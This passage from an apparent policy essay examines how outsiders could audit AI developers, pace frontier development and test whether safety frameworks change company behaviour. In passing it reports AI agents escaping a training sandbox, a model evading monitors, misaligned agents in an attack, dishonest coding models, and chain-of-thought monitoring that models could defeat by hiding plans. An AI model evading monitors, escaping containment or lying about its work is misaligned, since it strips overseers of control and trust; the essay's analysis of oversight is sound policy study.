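| Independence | Auditors can't own the client's shares or sell it most kinds of consulting | The company chooses the evaluator and its own criteria |
| Freedom to publish | The opinion appears in the annual report | The contract decides |
| Common yardstick | Shared accounting rules | Each company's own framework |

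The rules on independence are strict because auditors failed without them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Arthur Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers. After Enron collapsed, Congress made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing auditors. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Audit Committee Guide* (2023) lists monitoring the auditor's qualifications and independence as one of the committee's duties. The rules also stop committee members from taking consulting fees themselves. Minton (2003) collected public comments on this subject for the US securities regulator. The accord requires an independent committee but doesn't give it the power to choose the auditor. That power would be the most useful part of the rules to copy.

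There is experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some measurements repeated by other inspectors. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The same design would suit AI, with developers paying into a fund that an agency uses to pay evaluators. But misalignment is much harder to measure than factory smoke, so a second inspector might have good reasons to disagree with an honest evaluator.

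By this standard, Anthropic's evaluators have different weaknesses. Anthropic requires them to hold no equity in the company, and METR, a nonprofit that raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But METR acknowledges, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Accenture's weakness is that it sells AI services to businesses and in December 2025 formed a joint group with Anthropic to help customers adopt Claude. A financial auditor with a relationship like that would have to give up one role or the other.

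Even an independent auditor needs something to measure against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety, because companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outsiders should for now act more like scientists than accountants, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the company.

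This argument is persuasive for misalignment but less so for simpler questions. An auditor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to find out whether a company tested a model before its staff used it, or whether monitoring covered every server. It would be sensible to audit such procedures now and treat the harder questions as research.

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, which means they found no sign of a serious error, from reasonable assurance, which takes much more work and supports a positive opinion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. The lowest is a time-limited examination of particular systems. At higher levels the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.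 They recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's October review was based on a single document that Anthropic wrote, so it belongs at the bottom of such a scale or below it. The November assessment used eleven weeks of data and interviews and belongs higher, but it still depended on Anthropic's honesty about what data existed.

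### Security, scarcity and false comfort

Giving outsiders employee-like access increases the risk of theft, and evaluators are targets themselves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at its expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security.

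Having evaluators work on the developer's equipment reduces this danger because the secrets can stay on the developer's systems. Outsiders can also improve security. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both times, they found weaknesses the companies hadn't known about. Security concerns are therefore a good reason to vet evaluators and limit what they can copy, but not to keep them out.

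The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. If each of the six signatories had a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people who understand frontier models, have no stake in the companies and would accept less than the companies would pay them. METR also tests models before release and investigates incidents, so the same few people are needed for that work. AI companies and government compete for such people. By the time *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, appeared in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

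Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage of evaluators, because it takes years to train people who can tell when a developer's results are misleading. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend about $400 million a year, which would pay for 400 evaluators at a generous $1 million each. While more evaluators are being trained, a shared pool could give priority to the most capable models. Evaluators should also wait a year before taking a job with a company they have assessed, as US law already requires of some auditors who move to senior finance posts at their clients.

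The most serious objection to audits is that they can make people feel safer than they should. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's models are dangerous, and an evaluator approves 95 per cent of safe companies but also 60 per cent of dangerous ones. The evaluator's approval should lower their estimate only to about 7 per cent. If the evaluator approved just 10 per cent of dangerous companies, its approval should lower the estimate to about 1 per cent. The value of an approval depends on how often the evaluator would refuse a dangerous company, and nobody has measured that for frontier AI.

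Audits can fall short even in a mature profession. In 2023, inspectors from the US audit oversight board found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 per cent of the audits inspected, though the inspectors had chosen many of those audits because they looked risky. An agency could check AI evaluators too, by hiding known faults in a company's records and test systems and publishing the share that each evaluator finds. An evaluator that found 12 of 20 planted faults would probably miss at least two in five of the real ones, and more if the real ones were better hidden.

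## Agreeing limits on the pace of development

If outsiders can confirm that a company is keeping its promises, its rivals risk less by making the same ones. Companies could then agree to develop more capable models more slowly, so that safety work has time to keep up. Supporters call this pacing. In the two-company example, both companies would become cautious at the same time, so neither would have to go first. Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for pacing in autumn 2026.

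### The terms of an agreement

An agreement on pace needs a measure of capability that works the same way at every company, and a limit stated in terms of that measure. It also has to specify what a company must prove before it passes the limit, how others can check, and what happens if a company outside the agreement passes it first. Five companies might, for example, sign something like this:

> No member will train a model that scores above 80 on a test held by a neutral institute until it has shown that its monitors catch at least 99% of planted acts of sabotage. Inspectors may read the job logs of every large computing cluster. If a non-member's model scores above 80, the members will meet within two weeks to decide whether to keep the limit.

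The limit of 80 is fixed. No member may exceed it until someone learns to catch the sabotage, however long that takes. The companies could instead limit the rate of improvement, for example to 10 points a year. Investors would probably find a rate limit easier to accept, because a company would always know when it could advance again. But a rate limit would let a model go from 80 to 90 in a year even if the monitors had stopped working.

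The hardest clause to write is the one that says what members may do when a company outside the agreement passes the limit. If they may continue as soon as any outsider does so, the least careful company in the world sets the pace for everybody. But few companies would sign an agreement that made them hold back regardless, because that company might then take the lead.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

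People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive or hack in the ways researchers now need to study. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could now greatly reduce the danger.

The September essay proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Frontier developers would give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be hard to verify. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the idea within hours, while Jensen Huang of the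 chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a US federal law. As Parekh summarises them, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
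3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

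The power to block training would be the biggest change, since the evaluators now inside Anthropic can only assess and report.

### What a waiting period would do

The biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, according to the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would do this work with little or no human involvement. Amodei thinks that models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up or pause. But agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting, and researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

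A simple example shows how self-improvement could accelerate development beyond control and how a wait between generations might help. Suppose one generation of models takes 100 days to develop, and each later generation takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The first five generations take about 336 days, and the next five only about 110. If all capability research stopped for 60 days after each generation, the first five would take about 636 days and the next five about 410. The wait would slow progress most when progress is fastest, roughly doubling the time for the first five generations and nearly quadrupling it for the next five.

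A 60-day wait after each new AI model wouldn't stop research, because staff could carry on with the previous model. If that model let them work four-fifths as fast as the new one, the wait would delay progress by only 12 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that simulation, 60-day waits delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37 days.

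Nobody can yet test whether that model of progress is right, but the reason for the small effect is hard to avoid. A 60-day wait alone would probably not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. A stricter rule could bar companies from using *any* model above a fixed capability for AI research until they met a safety standard, so that they couldn't fall back on last month's model.

Any waiting rule also needs to define what counts as a new model. A company that trained its models continuously might have no obvious date on which the waiting period should start, and one that released many small improvements could argue that none was significant. Embedded evaluators could help by checking the company's logs to see which models its researchers were using.

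### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has begun experimenting with a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff may still use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the choice of 14 days, rather than the proposed 60 to 90, to investor pressure and the race with other companies. The two-company example would predict this, since a company that waits alone bears the whole burden. Amodei has said the period may get longer.

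Anthropic is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

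Moving senior researchers is probably the most convincing of these steps, because the company gives up work it could otherwise sell and can't easily reverse the move quickly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But no other company is required to follow. A day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

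### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, shared rules for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to link national and international standards. It argued that the United States should lead. The proposal followed talks between the United States and China, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

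By early October, people from AI companies, non-profits and government were discussing a limit on how intelligent a model may become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, describes it as a main topic of conversation at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed such limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold.

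The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because many other safeguards rely on this monitoring. Developers now monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model learns to hide its plans or no longer needs to write them down, this method will miss them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to this kind of monitoring.

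OpenAI would have to apply this test to models it already has, such as GPT-6 Astra, which could sometimes evade the company's monitors. The first limit might therefore fall above or below today's best models, depending on what rate of evasion counts as too high.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the November post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when a company proves something can be very strict, but it is a fair description of the proposal until somebody supplies a number.

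| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Capability in general, with credit to OpenAI for proposing perplexity | Perplexity, together with other measurements |
| Limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next, plus capability thresholds | A series of thresholds, with the first not yet set |
| Proof required | Gains in safety and security that match the gain in capability | Adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor models |
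| Verification | Embedded evaluators, and tests by government or licensed outsiders | Left open |
| Companies outside the agreement | A federal law for US developers, with export controls and diplomacy for China | Shared international standards, with no stated penalty |

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. If that probability averages one in four, the perplexity is 4, and the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

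The average is a geometric mean. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. Multiplying them gives 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

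OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on one set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

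Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as models' loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, both figures correspond to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model on average gives the right token about even odds. Models would take about eleven months to cross that range at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the recent rate, so a committee that met yearly to revise a limit would be far too slow.

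A company can calculate perplexity with little extra compute during pre-training, long before it could run a laboratory trial with novices. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, unlike a threshold based on training compute.

Perplexity scores on different texts aren't comparable, however. No model can get a perplexity below 10 on a string of random digits, because each digit has a one-in-ten chance of coming next. A model that scores 10 on those digits might score close to 1 on a standard legal notice that it has seen thousands of times. A limit of 3 would therefore be meaningful only if every company used the same text.

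Companies divide the same text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Comparing perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than they are.

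Companies could solve the token problem by measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token. Choosing the text is harder, because OpenAI's rivals can't test their models on its private code unless it hands the code over, and a public text would soon end up in somebody's training data. A neutral institute could keep a secret collection of texts and run the test itself, but it would need access to each company's unreleased base models.

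Perplexity would not measure danger even if it were calculated on a better text. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that it can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to real systems. Two base models with equal perplexity may also end up with very different abilities if one company trains its model to hack and the other doesn't. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model by putting all its effort into post-training.

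Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since it would combine perplexity with other measurements. Mowshowitz also supports perplexity as one measure among several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity would probably work best as a trigger for closer testing. A company whose base model reached an agreed score would have to stop and run the slower tests, and it could never use a good perplexity score to skip them.

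### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep models away from real systems. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They use the episode to argue for shared rules, so that careful companies don't fall behind.

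The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop, but it is weak evidence that rivals could trust each other to do so. Customers could keep using the models OpenAI had already released, so they would have noticed nothing. Steady electricity use at a data centre wouldn't have disproved the pause, because the company could have moved the chips to other work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it must have tested a frontier model by then. But the release doesn't establish when OpenAI restarted work on its most capable models, which it may not have released.

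A rival deciding whether to match such a pause would need to know the exact dates, which training runs stopped, what the chips were used for in the meantime and what OpenAI had to prove before it restarted. The use of the chips matters because a company that stops its largest run for three weeks but spends the time generating training data for it may lose only a few days. An auditor who could read the logs showing which jobs ran on which chips could detect this.

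Anthropic's delay is easier to check because the company announced the original month, the new month and the minimum length of the delay. METR's team inside the company could also notice if pre-training began early. But Anthropic alone will judge in January whether its safety work has gone well enough to start pre-training.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. Karpf argues that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf also argues that outside monitoring works only if a government requires it and can impose very large fines.

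The November essay partly answers this by calling for a law that would let outsiders block a model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by complying with the new rules. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for all of this.

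Anthropic's lobbying has been less demanding than the essay. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that the models behind the Hugging Face attack fell below them. On 7 December, Amodei acknowledged that the draft's clauses overriding state laws were too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented it as a seemingly complete bill. In the same post, which appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would support all five principles. Outsiders can test that promise by comparing the principles with the bills Anthropic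 backs or opposes in 2027.

Limiting the pace of development could also help the companies already in the lead, depending on the rule. A limit on capability hurts the leader most, because everyone else can catch up while it waits. Expensive audits hurt small companies more, which is a good reason to require them only of developers near the frontier. The leaders would gain most from a joint agreement to train less often, since each would save billions of dollars without losing customers to the others.

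### Competition law

Competition law exists partly to prevent agreements like those to limit the pace of development. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, and Felstead has warned that US antitrust law might forbid a joint pause. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

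A company may still slow down alone, as Anthropic has done, and companies may generally lobby together for a law. If Congress set the pace itself, companies wouldn't need an agreement. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law if officials approved the terms. It did something similar with the Defense Production Act, which gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they joined a government-sponsored agreement to supply medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. An American exemption wouldn't protect companies from European competition law, so the EU would have to agree as well.

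An exemption from competition law should cover only what safety requires. Companies need to share test results and the dates of training runs to maintain a limit on capability, but they don't need to discuss prices or divide up customers.

### China

According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, a long enough delay would erase that lead and put a less cautious developer in front.

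How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up about a month of the US lead over China, and a 60-day wait about four months. The United States could stay ahead after either delay, but not after the year or two that Amodei would like, unless it also slowed China down.

Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls on advanced chips, and supports three related bills. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese developers somewhat, if they depend on distilling American models, as US agencies allege. But export controls give China a reason to distrust an agreement, and Chinese officials would reasonably ask why they should hold back while the United States tries to keep its lead. The two governments have taken one modest step towards cooperation, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

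### Slowing down or stopping

Some critics think that pacing is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Even if superintelligence were six model generations away, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and fewer if research continued during them.

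The case for stopping rests on a bleaker view of safety research. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. If that is right, a few more months with the same methods would achieve very little.

Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first and partly because the world would lose its benefits. Amodei also believes that companies can build AI safely. That belief is the main point of disagreement, and nobody can settle it by argument because it depends on whether future research succeeds.

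A strict threshold would not require both sides to agree about this in advance. Companies would have to prove they could control a model before training it, so they would continue if the research succeeded and stop if it failed. People who want to stop should therefore care more about who can waive the proof than about whether the wait is 14 days or 60. They would also want the first threshold set no higher than the level of today's models, which neither company has proposed.

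## Testing whether self-imposed frameworks change behaviour

Pacing agreements, joint pledges and safety frameworks all assume that a company will act differently later because of a rule it accepts now. To show that this has happened, someone would have to find a case in which a company made a sacrifice it would not have made without the rule. Outsiders can often see what a company did, but they have to guess what it would have done otherwise, and most of the disagreement about self-regulation is about that guess.

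Publishing a policy, complying with it and changing behaviour because of it are different things. Suppose two developers each promise outside testers two months with each model. The first has always allowed two months, so it keeps the promise without changing anything. The second used to allow one week and now allows five, so it breaks the promise but gives testers five times as long as before. A study that counts only kept promises would record a success for the first developer and a failure for the second.

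Some observations are also much better evidence than others. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's framework affects its decisions. The figures below, which are invented but plausible, show how three observations would change that estimate.

| The company | Chance of this if the framework matters | Chance if it doesn't | New estimate that it matters |
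|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a cheap promise | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Delays a release after a bad test | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Gives up a profitable model while rivals sell theirs | 40% | 5% | 89% |

A cheap promise is almost worthless as evidence because most companies would keep it anyway.

### Who published a framework

The Seoul commitments set a deadline, so they offer a fairly clean test of whether signatories publish frameworks. Twelve of the twenty have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

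Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have prompted theirs. The other nine frameworks appeared afterwards, several in the days before the Paris deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have published none. This is decent evidence that the pledge made some companies publish. But the companies willing to sign were probably also more willing to write a framework, and the approaching EU rules gave them another reason to do so. The pledge did less to improve the frameworks' quality. xAI's first draft was mostly placeholders, Gallagher reports, and the company published a fuller version six months after the deadline.

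### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the seven original signatories of the 2023 commitments and nine companies that signed later. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

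The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Of the sixteen companies, three got two of the three available points, two got one and eleven got none, for a total of 8 points out of 48. This matches the 17 per cent average for this commitment in the paper's summary, but not the 22.9 per cent in its results.

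A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured disclosure, and they could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything. The original seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. The first group's earlier start probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring.

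### Grading frameworks and companies

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and Cohere, in last place, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of what a typical framework lacks already appears in a rival's.

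The grades apply only to the documents, so a company with detailed promises would score well even if it ignored them, while a careful company with a brief framework would score badly. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped to write.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Some indicators cover what companies did, such as how they responded to serious incidents. Others give credit for answering the questionnaire or endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company's grade depends slightly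 on whether it agrees with the institute. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, yet both scored slightly higher in the Index than xAI, which has. The Future of Life Institute attributes the two Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation. The differences are small and depend on the reviewers' judgement, but they fit the idea that a legal duty can achieve more than a framework that a company doesn't follow.

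The two ratings also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework had firmer wording, while the Index, which also covers research and testing, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. A company quoting its grade should therefore say whether the grade covers only its framework or also its research and testing.

### When the promise itself changes

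A company can improve its compliance record by promising less. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared individual commitments across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as strengthening a framework, the share of changes that weakened one falls to about 48 per cent. Companies seem to have added commitments while loosening existing ones, so whether the frameworks are weaker overall depends on how much the new commitments matter.

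Companies were also more open about strengthening their frameworks than about weakening them. Zhu checked whether readers could learn of each change, and its direction, from the company's own account of the revision. They could not for 64 per cent of changes, or for 30 per cent if a general hint is enough. Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed the example of a twofold speedup from its threshold for AI research.

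Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, including that of Anthropic's own documents, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. A developer can also weaken a promise without weakening its practices. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards when it dropped its promise to pause.

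Still, companies have retreated from their most important promises. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

### Cases and their rival explanations

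Individual decisions can show more than ratings, provided that something other than the framework doesn't explain them equally well.

| Event | What it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 | The policy required precautions unless tests ruled out the danger, and the company took them | The cost was bearable, and a biological attack using its model would have ruined the company |
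| OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 | It acted because the model might have reached its framework's highest level | The Hugging Face attack had just brought an investigation and terrible publicity |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It gave up a product because of bad test results | Customers don't want a model that deceives them |
| OpenAI paused training in September 2026 | It accepted a competitive cost | It had to repair the test environment anyway, and faced legal risk if it didn't |
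| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | The rule gave way when keeping it might have become expensive | The company had learned that its thresholds were too ambiguous |
| Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card late | The launch mattered more than the promise | Google believed that an experimental release didn't count |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly didn't get its promised compute | Products took priority over safety research | Chips were scarce and the promise was vague |

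The ASL-3 case is the best evidence that a framework has changed what a company did. A company worried only about its reputation could have pointed to the inconclusive tests and released the model with its ordinary safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of that policy, wrote in a passage Gallagher quotes that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His remark is good evidence that staff took the framework seriously, but it also shows how a framework can change behaviour for the worse. If crossing a threshold is very burdensome, the company has a reason to interpret its own tests generously.

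OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are harder to interpret. It tied the Astra delay to a level in its framework, and *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that it also paused its largest reinforcement-learning run that month. But this came only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody can separate the effect of the framework from that of the scandal. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence of the framework's effect, because the framework sets no thresholds for deception. Anthropic's delay in November went beyond anything its policy clearly required. Some of the costliest restraint of 2026 therefore seems to have come from executives' judgement or outside pressure, and might have happened without any framework.

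xAI provides the clearest evidence on the other side. A week after it published its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that the model was for coding, so the threshold didn't apply. This isn't persuasive, since a coding agent that lies about its work may do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation. The number was public and the model was well past it, yet the company released the model anyway.

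Most thresholds are less precise, so it is harder to show that a company has crossed one. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics argued that its framework then required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were required only if a model could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

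The public record is also biased in both directions. If a company decides not to train a dangerous model because of its framework, outsiders may never hear of it, whereas they can easily notice when a document is published late. But companies also publicise the sacrifices they make and have little reason to mention the tests they skip.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation long before AI companies did, and researchers measured the result. Its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people in India and the industry's reputation collapsed. Nash observes that trade associations tend to adopt such codes when the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

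Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing pollution, for example, but let it choose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

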